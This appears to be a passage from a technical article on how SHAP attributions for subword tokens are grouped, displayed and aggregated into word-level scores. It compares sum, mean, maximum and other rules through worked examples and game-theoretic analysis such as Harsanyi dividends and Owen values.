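In the first row, "disappointing" scores three times as high as "not" only because of how the tokeniser splits the words. SHAP never tested the two words separately, so the scores are not evidence that one matters more than the other. Whenever SHAP leaves credit on a group, the rule therefore favours rare words and names, which tend to have more fragments.

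The film sentence shows this step in a real output. The scores in the notes fall into four sets of identical values.

| Tokens | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "What", "a" | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| "great", "movie" | 3.89 | 7.79 |
| "!" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "if", "you", "have", "no", "taste", "." | −0.17 | −1.00 |

"Great" and "movie" have the same score to seven decimal places, although only "great" is praise. The total in the last row is the −1.00 calculated above for the whole second half. SHAP never split that half, so "no" and "taste" have the same score as the full stop. The version in the notes allowed only 248 runs after the first two, about half of what a complete split needs, and the ties suggest that SHAP stopped even sooner here.

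SHAP measures only the total for each set, shown in the right-hand column, and divides it equally among the set's members. Someone who read the equal scores as word importance would conclude, without support from the model's outputs, that the model hardly distinguishes "great" from "movie" and that the article "a" matters five times as much as the exclamation mark.

Identical scores are a useful warning that SHAP may not have tested every token, but it may also have skipped some tests when the scores differ. The queue treats each context separately, so SHAP may split "great movie" with the rest of the sentence hidden, then run out of evaluations before it splits the pair with the rest visible. The two scores would then differ, but part of each would still be an equal share.

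### What the text plot shows

SHAP's text plot groups tokens a second time, for display. An explanation from PartitionExplainer includes the credit left on each group as well as the final token scores. The plot uses this information to determine whether to show a group as one chunk.

The plot uses a setting called `grouping_threshold`, which is 0.01 by default according to the SHAP documentation, to decide whether to show a group of tokens as a single chunk. It divides the credit left on the group by the group's number of tokens, and shows one chunk if every per-token amount further down the branch is less than 1% of that figure. With 0.8 left on a group of four tokens, the figure is 0.2 per token, so every per-token amount inside the group would have to be below 0.002. An unsplit group has no credit recorded inside it, so it always appears as one chunk. "Great movie" would appear as one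 chunk with a total of 7.79, which reflects what SHAP measured more accurately than two scores of 3.89.

Chunks can be very long. In SHAP's film reviews, one chunk covers 157 tokens and has a total of −0.086, which the plot labels "-0.086 / 157".

In one review, the label for "lovable" is "2.385 / 2", where 2.385 is the word's total score and 2 is its number of tokens. A reader could easily take this for a division. "Impressive", a single token, has a total of 2.222, so "lovable" ranks slightly higher. SHAP's plot for models that generate text instead shows the total divided by the number of tokens, which would give "lovable" 1.19 and rank it far below "impressive".

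If the plot does open up a group, it splits the group's leftover credit equally between the two branches, whatever their sizes. Suppose "not" has a measured score of 0.1, and its group with "disappointing" has 0.8 left over. The stored scores would be 0.3 for "not" and 0.6 for the three fragments of "disappointing" together. The plot would show 0.5 for "not" and a total of 0.4 for the fragments, which reverses the two words' ranking. Two people could therefore disagree about which word scored higher in the same run if one copied numbers from the plot and the other read them from the stored explanation.

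The plot also deletes every "##" that follows a space, so a chunk reading "lov ##able" would become "lovable". It doesn't remove "Ġ" or "▁", but these rarely reach the plot because the masker normally cuts its segments from the original string. Removing the marks changes only the display, so two fragments shown without a gap between them still have separate scores.

### Settings that change the scores

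The simplest way to avoid equal shares is to raise the limit, `max_evals`. If SHAP finishes splitting, no credit remains on groups, and token counts no longer determine the shares. But the number of runs grows quadratically with the number of tokens, which soon becomes a problem for long texts. A balanced tree over 256 tokens needs more than 43,000 runs.

The `fixed_context` option reduces the number of model runs. With a value of 0, SHAP tests each branch only while the other is hidden, and with a value of 1, only while the other is visible. Either setting needs two runs per fork, or 24 for the film sentence instead of 494. SHAP's text-plot notebook sets the option to 1.

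The saving brings token counts back into the scores, even if SHAP splits every group. A single context leaves out the interaction between the branches, which for the two halves of the film sentence is

$$8.78-8.45-(-3.03)+(-0.69)=2.67.$$

In the default mode, SHAP splits the 2.67 equally between the two halves. With a fixed context of 0, it leaves the 2.67 on the parent group and passes it down by token count, so the first half gets 5/11 and the second gets 6/11. Their totals change from 10.47 and −1.00 to 10.35 and −0.88. The shift is small because the halves have nearly equal numbers of tokens. If the two parts were "not" and a word of three fragments, SHAP would split the interaction one to three, even though the interaction between a negation and the word it negates is often what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

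Users can also change the tree. PartitionExplainer reads it from the masker, so a custom masker can supply one that joins the fragments of every word first. In the source code, SHAP also treats a group as a single unit and never splits it if the "distance" value in the group's row of the matrix is negative. Setting a negative distance for every split word would stop SHAP from running the model on half-hidden words. SHAP would still return a score for each fragment, but these would be equal shares of the word's credit and would add up to the word's score.

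Other SHAP algorithms may still use the tree. According to *SHAP源码之Masker*, PermutationExplainer also draws its random orders from the tree if the masker provides one. But it changes one token at a time, so it assigns credit to individual tokens rather than groups.

Even a tree that respects word boundaries treats the fragments of a three-part word unequally, because every fork has only two branches. The previous section described a word worth 0.9 that any one of its three fragments is enough to identify, so each fragment has a Shapley value of 0.3. If the tree joins the first two fragments and then adds the third, the third comes before the other two in half of the permitted orders, so it gets 0.45 and the others get 0.225 each. The word's total is still 0.9, but its last fragment appears twice as important as either of the others only because of its place in the tree.

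CoalitionExplainer, which SHAP added in version 0.48.0, removes this restriction. The user writes the groups as a nested dictionary, and a group can have any number of members, so a word's three fragments could be equal members of one group. The California notebook checks that CoalitionExplainer reproduces exact Shapley values when there are no groups and PartitionExplainer's values when the groups form the same binary tree. The notebook groups columns of housing data, though, and text would need a new dictionary for every sentence. The computation doubles with each additional member of a group. This is manageable for three fragments, but a 20-word sentence would need an intermediate level of phrases, which someone would have to choose.

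## Rules for turning fragment scores into a word score

SHAP outputs one score per token, no matter how it groups the tokens while dividing the credit. The explanation library ferret returns these scores without merging them, so a user who wants word scores has to compute them. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a library for explaining text-generating models, describes this kind of aggregation as fundamental but often overlooked.

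A program first determines which tokens belong to which word, then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the scores of a word's fragments into one number. Either step can change which word ranks first.

### Matching tokens to words

Some programs find words by looking for boundary marks such as "Ġ" or "##" in the tokens. Others take each token's start and end character positions from the tokeniser and assign the token to the word at that place in the text. Using positions avoids the special code that boundary marks require for each type of tokeniser.

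SHAP's own output usually has no boundary marks except spaces. In the segments "weig" and "h ", for example, only the trailing space shows that the word is complete, so a program that strips spaces before looking for boundaries will run words together.

Ghosh grouped tokens into words using marks such as "Ġ", or the spaces in the original text where a token had no mark. Some words still came out joined, such as "tuesdayquoting" and "nationalismfueled", possibly because marks were missing. Ghosh added rules that split a string between a lower-case letter and a capital, at hyphens and other punctuation, and after common endings such as "day", "ing", "ed" and "ly" if a new word could start there. The rule for endings could also split intact words, such as "daylight" after "day".

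Another repair turned "dmnboasted" into "boasted", one of the strongest indicators of bias that Ghosh reports for one of the two detectors. Ghosh doesn't specify whether the score for "boasted" still includes the score of "dmn".

Even with exact token positions, a word's score depends on what counts as a word. In the film sentence from the previous section, "movie" scored 3.89 and the exclamation mark after it scored 0.24, so splitting on spaces gives "movie!" a score of 4.13. In the second half of that sentence, every token scored −0.17, so "taste." gets −0.33, twice the score of "no", only because it includes a full stop. Scoring punctuation separately avoids this. Deleting the punctuation scores would too, but the remaining scores would no longer add up to the model's output.

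Hyphens raise a similar problem. Splitting at spaces keeps "far-right" whole, while splitting at punctuation gives "far", "-" and "right". In a study of political news, splitting at punctuation would mix the credit for "far-right" with the credit for "right" meaning "correct".

A token can belong to two words when the text contains an apostrophe. BERT's tokeniser splits "don't" into "don", "'" and "t", but many language datasets split it into "do" and "n't". The overlap rule in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* would then count "don" twice, because it shares characters with both words. If the three tokens score −0.2, 0 and −0.1, "do" gets −0.2 and "n't" gets −0.3, for a total of −0.5 instead of −0.3. To prevent this, a program can assign each token only to the word that contains most of its characters.

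The special tokens at the start and end of a text are not part of any word, and ferret sets their scores to zero. This should not discard any of the attribution, because SHAP never hides those tokens. Because ferret matches scores to tokens by position, any difference between SHAP's token list and ferret's would shift every later score to the wrong token.

### Six rules and one ranking

Let a word have $k$ fragments with scores $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$. Suppose a tokeniser splits "unbelievable" into "un" (−0.10), "believ" (+0.50) and "able" (+0.20), and the same review contains the one-token word "good" (+0.40). The word "good" scores 0.40 under every rule.

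| Rule | Formula | "unbelievable" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_j\phi_j$ | 0.60 | "unbelievable" |
| Mean | $\frac1k\sum_j\phi_j$ | 0.20 | "good" |
| Maximum | $\max_j\phi_j$ | 0.50 | "unbelievable" |
| Largest absolute value | $\phi_{j^*}$ with $j^*=\arg\max_j\lvert\phi_j\rvert$ | 0.50 | "unbelievable" |
| First fragment | $\phi_1$ | −0.10 | "good" |
| Last fragment | $\phi_k$ | 0.20 | "good" |

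Only the sum preserves additivity. If each token belongs to exactly one word, then

$$\sum_{w}\sum_{j\in w}\phi_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing).$$

If the review consisted of just these two words, the token scores would add up to 1.00, and so would the summed word scores. The means would add up to 0.60 and the maxima to 0.90, so neither could be read as shares of the prediction. Ghosh gives additivity as the reason for summing. Summing preserves the total for the text, but it doesn't guarantee that each word gets the score it would have had if SHAP had treated it as a single player.

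The maximum can hide negative effects. In the "charmless" example, "charm" scored 0 and "less" scored −0.7, so the maximum is 0, as if the word had no influence. When all of a word's fragments have negative scores, the maximum is the one closest to zero.

Taking the fragment score with the largest absolute value, with its sign, gives "charmless" a score of −0.7. Inseq does this by default when it merges a span of tokens. Its documentation gives the example of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1, which become −0.7, whereas their sum is −0.3. The rule is unstable when two fragments have opposite scores of similar size. Scores of 0.50 and −0.49 give 0.50, while 0.49 and −0.50 give −0.50, although the sum changes only from 0.01 to −0.01.

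The fragments of a negated word can be expected to have scores with opposite signs. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) studied how language models handle negative affixes such as "un-" and "-less", using Integrated Gradients, which computes scores from the model's gradients rather than by masking. When the task was to classify the sentiment of single words, it found high scores on affixes that turned a positive or neutral root negative. It found no clear pattern when the task was to detect negation. A first-fragment rule would pick out the "un" of "unhappy" but miss the "less" of "charmless", and a last-fragment rule would do the opposite.

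The first-fragment and last-fragment rules make more sense for word vectors than for SHAP scores. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) uses them, along with averaging, to get one vector for each word from the vectors a model computes for the word's fragments. A transformer mixes information between positions, so the first fragment's vector can contain information about the whole word. The first fragment's SHAP score cannot represent the whole word, because SHAP divides the word's credit among its fragments.

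In a study of gender bias in Turkish-to-English translation, Sarti and colleagues gave each occupation with several tokens the score of its first token. For their example, "bilim insanı" ("scientist", literally "science person"), that score covers at most "science". They ranked 49 occupations by their scores and compared the ranking with labour statistics.

A word's first fragment may contain no letters. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explained the prediction of each word through its first token. With Llama-2 and Phi-2, a leading space sometimes made that token an empty string, so the procedure used the second token instead.

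### Long words and short words

The mean divides a word's credit by its number of fragments, so splitting a word lowers its score. Suppose another tokeniser kept "unbelievable" whole and SHAP gave it 0.60. The mean would be 0.60 with that tokeniser and 0.20 with the one that splits the word into three, even though the total effect is the same.

*More Than Words* averaged fragment scores to get word scores for the texts it showed to survey participants. Its example is "ailments", which the tokeniser splits into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents". It merged the scores to spare participants the complexity of fragments, but this does not explain why it chose the mean. Tokenisers often split medical terms, so the mean could lower the ranking of the most informative words in a medical text.

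Summing, by contrast, can accumulate errors. If each fragment's score contains an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ for the sum of $k$ fragments and $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ for their mean. For three fragments, these are about $1.73\sigma$ and $0.58\sigma$. Taking the maximum also biases the score upward. If three fragments have no real effect and their scores are normally distributed noise, their maximum averages about $+0.85\sigma$, compared with zero for an irrelevant one-token word.

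The errors in a word's fragment scores are often not independent. When PartitionExplainer's tree has a branch for the word, SHAP measures the effect of the whole branch before dividing it between the fragments. An error in that division cancels out when the fragment scores are summed.

For signed SHAP scores, the sum is a better default than the mean. The mean looks better when SHAP stops early and leaves equal shares on the tokens of an unsplit group. In the previous section's example, summing made "disappointing" three times as important as "not". Averaging gives both words 0.2, which is fairer when SHAP has not tested them separately. But raising the limit on model runs fixes that problem, and the mean would still understate the importance of split words afterwards.

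### What happens without aggregation

Many explanations list only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a tokeniser cuts "unbelievable" more finely, into "un" (−0.10), "be" (0.25), "liev" (0.25) and "able" (0.20), which still sum to 0.60. The review also contains "good" (0.40), "plot" (0.30) and "cast" (0.28). These three words are the top three tokens, so a list of three leaves out every part of "unbelievable", although that word has the highest summed score.

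*DePass* (2025), which introduces a different attribution method, shows credit spreading in the same way across "Catal" and "onia", the two fragments of "Catalonia". It describes the token scores as still highly informative. This description is easier to accept for a complete heat map, where a reader can see both fragments side by side, than for a list that shows only a few entries.

A split word can also take up too many places in a list of top-scoring tokens. *Learning to Explain* (2026) compares several explanation methods, including SHAP, with words marked as important in reference annotations. For each method, it discards negative scores and selects the $K$ highest-scoring tokens, where $K$ is the average number of marked words: 3 for film reviews, 15 for ungrammatical sentences and 9 for hate speech. If the only words are "good" and "unbelievable", with the original three-way split,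 the top three tokens are "believ", "good" and "able", which cover only two words.

*Learning to Explain* gives each word the maximum of its fragments' scores, so that differences in subword splitting don't affect the evaluation. The maximum keeps word scores on the same scale as token scores, but it still depends on how the word is split. For "unbelievable", it is 0.50 with the coarser split and 0.25 with the finer one, although the fragments' scores add up to 0.60 in both cases.

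### What published pipelines do

Taking the maximum partly goes back to research on attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared several models with the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. The models split words differently, so the researchers aligned the tokens with the words in the eye-tracking data and took the maximum when a word contained several tokens. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) cites that work for its own use of the maximum. Attention weights are never negative, but SHAP scores can be, so taking the maximum of SHAP scores can hide a negative effect.

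*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* uses SHAP as a baseline for finding the unsafe words in a prompt. It sums each word's fragment scores, chooses the threshold that gives the best word-level F1 on development data, and applies that threshold to the test data. F1 penalises both missed words and false alarms.

Tuning the threshold makes the overall scale of the scores irrelevant, since doubling every score would double the threshold. It cannot make up for a different aggregation rule, because the mean divides each word's score by its number of fragments, which varies between words. A threshold of 0.5 on the sums marks only "unbelievable", and a threshold of 0.3 on the means marks only "good". Errors in the fragment scores can also add up in the sum, which gives long words more chances to cross the threshold.

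*TokenShapley* (2025) presents a method for tracing a model's answer back to the documents it was given. The method sums scores over all tokens of the answer, then over all tokens in a source passage. The paper justifies the first sum by linearity, the property that when two games are added together, each player's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the separate games. Linearity applies here because each answer token is a separate game. It doesn't cover the second sum, which combines players within one game, as merging fragments does. The justification for the second sum is that it preserves the total.

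Words that a model generates need different rules. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, criticises earlier work for averaging the probabilities of a generated word's fragments or taking their maximum. It multiplies them instead and accounts for whether the next token begins a new word, because the fragments could be the start of a longer one. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) also multiply the probabilities of generated tokens by default, but use the largest absolute value for attribution scores. The 2025 paper's criticism concerns probabilities, so it doesn't settle how to combine the scores of input fragments.

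Few studies compare the rules directly, and the closest comparisons score units other than words. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole worked examples in a prompt. Summing the token scores and taking their maximum gave the same overall trend. Treating each example as one unit also made little difference, except for one method on one task. However, examples in a prompt often have a similar format and length, while a word may have one fragment or six.

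*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that perturbing whole words gave much more reliable results on word-based tasks than aggregating finer scores. Neither comparison tested the six rules on SHAP scores within words, so the case for summing rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

### Word importance across a corpus

Researchers also combine word scores from many texts to find out which words matter most to a model in general. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, used this approach to compare two language models by topic. They ran SHAP's partition method on each text and summed the fragment scores within each word. If $\hat v_{ij}$ is the summed score of the $j$-th word in text $i$, the importance of word $w$ in the whole corpus is

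$$g_w=C(w)\sum_i\ \sum_{j:\,\text{word } j \text{ is } w}\lvert\hat v_{ij}\rvert .$$

The weight $C(w)$ determines how much a word's frequency affects its score. With $C(w)=1$, a word that scores 0.01 in a thousand places gets a total of 10 and outranks a word that scores 1.0 in five places. Havaldar and colleagues instead set $C(w)$ to one divided by the word's number of occurrences, which turns the total into an average. In their illustration, "tasty" has scores of 0.73 and 1.29, which average 1.01.

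Ranking words by average score favours rare words, because a word that occurs only once needs just one high score to rank near the top. Ghosh also ranked words by average absolute score, using samples of 237 and 212 sentences for the two bias detectors. The top words include "heartlessness" and "flippantly", which may occur only once in samples of that size. Ghosh recorded how often each word occurred too, which readers need to know to judge such a ranking.

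The order of summing and taking absolute values can change the score of a word split into fragments. Summing first gives "unbelievable" 0.60, while taking absolute values first gives 0.80. If two fragments score 0.5 and −0.5, the results are 0 and 1.0. The order makes no difference for a one-token word, so taking absolute values first can only raise the scores of split words relative to unsplit ones. Havaldar and colleagues avoid this by summing the fragments first.

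The choice of rule is less clear when combining a word's scores across texts. Suppose "unpredictable" scores +0.6 in a review of a thriller and −0.5 in a review of a car, while "pleasant" scores +0.2 in both.

| Order across texts | "unpredictable" | "pleasant" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute values, then average | 0.55 | 0.20 | "unpredictable" |
| average, then absolute value | 0.05 | 0.20 | "pleasant" |

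Averaging a word's absolute scores measures how strongly it affects individual predictions. Averaging its signed scores and then taking the absolute value measures whether it pushes predictions consistently in one direction. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) used the second method, averaging over all utterances and selecting the 20 words with the largest results. A word like "unpredictable" would probably be missing from such a list because its positive and negative scores can cancel out. Ghosh calculated both the average absolute score and the average signed score. Words with a large gap between the two are those whose effect depends on context.

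Averaging a word's signed scores before taking the absolute value reduces random error. If an irrelevant word's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their signed average shrinks towards zero as the word occurs more often, while the average of their absolute values stays near $0.8\sigma$.

Havaldar and colleagues describe a variant that delays the absolute value further. It adds up signed word scores within each text, combines them into topic scores, and takes absolute values only when adding those scores across texts. The topic scores for a single text still account for the model's output, provided each word's topic weights add up to 1. But opposite effects can cancel within a topic. If a restaurant review contains "tasty" at +0.7 and "bland" at −0.6, the food topic gets 0.1 for that review, compared with 1.3 if the absolute values are taken first.

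*TopEx* compares DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, which both use byte-level BPE and split words the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether summed scores remain comparable between models that split the same word differently, such as BERT and GPT-2.

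## Why the sum of fragment scores can differ from the word's own score

A word's summed fragment scores can differ from the score it would have had as a single player, because the two calculations average over different orders. If "dis", "appoint" and "ing" are separate players, "not" can join after "dis" but before "ing", so its score depends partly on the model's output when only part of the word is present. With these four players, "not" joins a partly present word in half of all orders, which never happens when "disappointing" is a single player. Both sets of scores add up to the same total, so if splitting the word lowers the score of "not", it raises the summed score of "disappointing" by the same amount, and vice versa.

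### Dividing the output into interactions

To calculate the difference exactly, let $m(S)$ be the part of the output that appears only when all members of the set $S$ are visible together:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. For a single player, $m$ is the change in output the player causes alone. For a pair, it is the joint change minus the two individual changes. In the "charmless" example, "charm" alone changes the output by 0.6, "less" alone by −0.1, and both together by −0.7. The interaction term for the pair is therefore −0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −1.2.

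The Shapley value divides every term equally among its members, as Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, set out:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The shares are equal because a term enters the output when the last member of $S$ joins, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. For "charmless", the formula gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "charm" and −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 for "less", the same scores as before.

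Now take one word and a set $S$ that contains $k$ of its fragments and $r$ other players. Summing the fragment scores gives the word $k$ of the $k+r$ equal shares. If the word is a single player, its $k$ fragments count as one member, so it gets one of $r+1$ shares. The sum therefore exceeds the word's own score by

$$\left(\frac{k}{k+r}-\frac{1}{r+1}\right)m(S)=\frac{r(k-1)}{(k+r)(r+1)}\,m(S),$$

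added up over all sets $S$ that contain at least one of the word's fragments. Kępczyński and Skibski derive the same two weights for groups of players in general.

The difference is zero if $r=0$, so interactions inside the word don't contribute to it, however strong they are. It is also zero if $k=1$. A gap therefore requires an interaction between at least two fragments of the word and at least one player outside it. If all interactions involve only two players, the two methods agree, as Kępczyński and Skibski show for games played on a network of weighted links. A language model's interactions are unlikely to be limited to pairs. The effect of "not" on "disappointing" presumably depends on the whole word, and Mosca and colleagues cite strong interactions between words as a reason scoring single features oversimplifies text.

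The formula also shows when half-hidden words can distort a word's total. In "charmless", reading "less" as a separate word moved 0.15 from one fragment to the other but left the total at −0.7, because the review contained no other players. In a longer text, the effect of the stray "less" on the model's output may depend on which other words are visible. If it does, the distortion appears in terms with $r>0$, and summing the fragments no longer removes it.

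### Words that need each other and words that can replace each other

Suppose a model returns 1 if "not", "dis", "appoint" and "ing" are all visible, and 0 otherwise. The only interaction term is $m=1$ for the full set, so each token gets 1/4. The fragments of "disappointing" add up to 3/4, and "not" gets 1/4. If each word were a single player, each would get 1/2, since neither has any effect without the other. The three-to-one ratio comes entirely from how the tokeniser splits the words. If it had split "disappointing" into six fragments, they would add up to 6/7.

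In a second invented example, the model returns 1 if "great" is visible or if both "fant" and "astic" are visible, and 0 otherwise.

| Set $S$ | $m(S)$ | Share of "great" | Summed share of "fant" and "astic" | Share of "fantastic" as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "fant", "astic" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| Total | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

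The −1 in the third row corrects for double counting, because the output is still only 1 when both words are visible. Splitting "fantastic" raises its share of that correction from half to two thirds.

In these two examples, splitting a word raises its credit when it needs its partner and lowers its credit when it duplicates its partner. Both examples assume that the model needs every fragment to identify the word. If one fragment is enough, the effect reverses. The table shows the summed score of a two-fragment word paired with a one-token word. If the split word were treated as a single player, it would get 1/2 in all four cases.

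| | Both fragments needed | Either fragment enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Either word enough | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The earlier "no unicorns" example belongs in the top right cell. The bottom right cell matches an example in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), a paper on how to pay people who sell data for machine learning. In that example, two sellers offer the same feature, and the Shapley value gives each half the revenue. If one seller lists the feature twice, that seller's share rises to 2/3, although the buyer learns nothing new.

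The text alone therefore doesn't determine whether a long word's summed score is too high or too low. It depends on whether the model can recognise the word from a fragment, such as "unicorns" from "unic", which may vary between words and models.

So far, only one word has been merged at a time, but a word-level explanation merges all of them. This can change the scores of unsplit words too, as when "not" goes from 1/4 to 1/2. If $S$ contains tokens from $c$ different words, each word gets $1/c$ of $m(S)$ when all words are single players. Summing fragment scores instead gives a word with $k$ fragments in $S$ a share of $k/|S|$. The two shares are equal when the word has the average number of fragments in $S$. For example, if the model needed all six tokens of two three-fragment words, each word would get 1/2 by either method. When the model needs every token, then, any gap comes from uneven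 splitting. Merging only one of the two words would give 1/4 to the merged word and 3/4 to the other.

### When Owen values remove the gap

If each word is a group, the Owen value divides $m(S)$ equally among the $c$ words with fragments in $S$, then divides each word's share equally among its fragments in $S$. If a word has $k$ fragments in $S$, each gets $m(S)/(ck)$ and together they get $m(S)/c$, which is what the word would get if every word were a single player.

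The Owen values in a group add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups, a general property that He, Shan and Zhou (2025) credit to Winter (1992) in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*. In the first example, each fragment of "disappointing" gets 1/6 and "not" gets 1/2. In the second, "fant" and "astic" get 1/4 each and "great" gets 1/2.

PartitionExplainer groups tokens in a binary tree, so the rule about group credit in SHAP's documentation applies to a word only if the word has its own branch. The table shows the scores for the "not disappointing" example under different trees, assuming SHAP has enough model runs to split every group.

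| Grouping | "not" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley values) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| "not" against "dis", "appoint", "ing" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not", "dis" against "appoint", "ing" | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| "not", "dis", then "appoint", then "ing" | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Each fork divides the credit equally between its two branches. In the third row, each half of the tree gets 1/2 and each token gets 1/4, so the grouping doesn't change the scores. In the last row, "ing" gets 1/2 because it joins the tree last, "appoint" gets 1/4, and "not" and "dis" get 1/8 each. Only the second row has a branch that contains all of "disappointing" and nothing else.

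"Not" is a single token, so it is a branch of its own in every tree, but its score still ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. A check that the tree keeps a word together must therefore also cover the words it interacts with.

Even when the tree keeps each word's fragments together, their summed score may differ from the word's ordinary Shapley value. For example, if the model's output rises from 0 to 1 only when three words are all present, a binary tree gives them scores of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/3 each. With a tree that respects word boundaries, word scores don't depend on how the tokeniser splits the words, as long as the tree above the words stays the same, but they still depend on how the tree groups words into phrases.

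### Grouping before or after the calculation

Statisticians face the same choice when a model has too many features to explain one by one. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, compared treating each group of features as a single player with adding up the feature scores afterwards, which they call post-grouped Shapley. They proved that the two methods give the same scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent.

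The first condition rules out interactions between groups. Jullum and colleagues need the second because they average over hidden features given the visible ones, so a visible feature can provide information about a hidden one in another group. SHAP's text masker doesn't average this way, so for text it is enough that the model's output on masked texts is a sum of separate effects, one per word.

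Jullum and colleagues also tested cases that break these conditions, using ten simulated features. They added products of pairs of features from different groups to a linear regression model. With uncorrelated features, this produced no noticeable gap, as the formula above predicts for interactions between pairs. They reported a large gap for a nonlinear model with uncorrelated features, but that model's interactions were also between pairs, so exact Shapley values would show no gap. The result is therefore not good evidence that the order of grouping matters.

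They conclude that there is no reason to prefer post-grouping, because the sums are not generally proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. This argument is convincing when the user needs only the group scores. A user who also wants the fragment scores can use Owen values, which provide both.

Kępczyński and Skibski object to both methods. In their example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Both methods give the pair A and B the same score as the pair A and C, although removing A and C stops all production and removing A and B stops only half. Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, gives a group one share, $m(S)/|S|$, for each set $S$ that contains at least one of its members, however many it contains. The pair A and C then scores 1, and A and B scores 1/2.

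This is useful for finding the group whose removal does the most damage, but it is a poor way to score a word that has been split into fragments. It would give "charmless" a score of 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.1, although the whole word changes the output by −0.7.

Another option is to replace the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition of the others. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) points out that merging or splitting two players leaves their combined Banzhaf value unchanged. This would remove the gap for words of two fragments, but not for words of three or more. In the "not disappointing" example, each token changes the output when added to only one of the eight coalitions of the other three, so it scores 1/8. The word's three fragments add up to 3/8, while the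 word as a single player would score 1/2. Banzhaf values also break additivity, since the four tokens here add up to 1/2 although the output changes by 1.

### Evidence from tables of data

The choice of units also affects SHAP scores for tabular data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues trained models on US census data and changed how they encoded age and race. For some people, sorting ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. In a model of public health insurance coverage, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use such changes to hide discrimination from an auditor.

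The 20-place shifts came from experiments that retrained the model for each encoding, so some of the change may come from differences between the models. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used the same random forest throughout to predict income, and explained its predictions for 120 people using six ways of sorting ages into ranges. In all six, SHAP's score for age changed by more than its random sampling error. The ranking of features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979.

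Patel also proves that, for the SHAP algorithm in the study, sorting ages into ranges is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model on different data. With three ranges of equal width, for example, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Merging fragments, by contrast, changes only the set of partly masked texts. The model still receives the same full text and returns the same output. The age results therefore confirm that explanations depend on how the data is prepared, but they don't show how large the gap between fragment and word scores is.

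One-hot encoding is a closer parallel because it replaces a category such as occupation with a yes-or-no column for each possible value, much as a tokeniser replaces a word with several tokens. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of these columns to measure the total effect of race. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping the columns before calculating the scores. Patel likewise keeps occupation as a single player, because it would otherwise receive 15 separate scores.

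### Do the two scores answer different questions?

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the answer among the parts of the prompt (the players). Mohammadi then measured the share of the credit, ignoring sign, that went to the four facts that should matter, which were two prices and two travel times. For the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share depended heavily on the choice of players.

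| Players | Share of credit for prices and travel times |
|---|---|
| every word separately | 19.1% |
| ten longer spans | 40.8% |
| the four facts, and everything else as one player | 64.7% |

When every word was a player, the share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% as the placeholder for hidden words or the scale of the output changed. Changing the players had a much larger effect, partly for reasons other than the gap derived above. When a price shares a span with its neighbours, its score includes their contributions, and positive and negative scores cancel when words are pooled.

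Mohammadi doesn't regard any of these shares as an error. The players, the reference text and the output scale determine what a game measures, so a study should report all three. On this view, 3/4 and 1/2 are both correct for "disappointing". 3/4 is the combined score of three fragments that SHAP can hide separately, and 1/2 is the score of the word when SHAP always shows or hides it whole.

Both numbers follow correctly from the model's outputs, as this defence says, but that doesn't make them equally good measures of how much the word mattered, which is what readers of a word-level explanation usually want to know. Suppose two models give the same output for every text in which each word is either complete or fully masked. One keeps "disappointing" whole, and the other splits it into three tokens. With words as players, the two models get identical explanations. If fragment scores are summed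 instead, "disappointing" can score 1/2 for one model and 3/4 for the other. This difference depends entirely on texts with partly masked words, which aren't relevant to the reader's question.

Fragments are the better players for questions about the fragments themselves, such as how truncating words affects a classifier's output or whether the "un" in "unhappy" influences it. The separate scores show each fragment's contribution, which their sum would hide.

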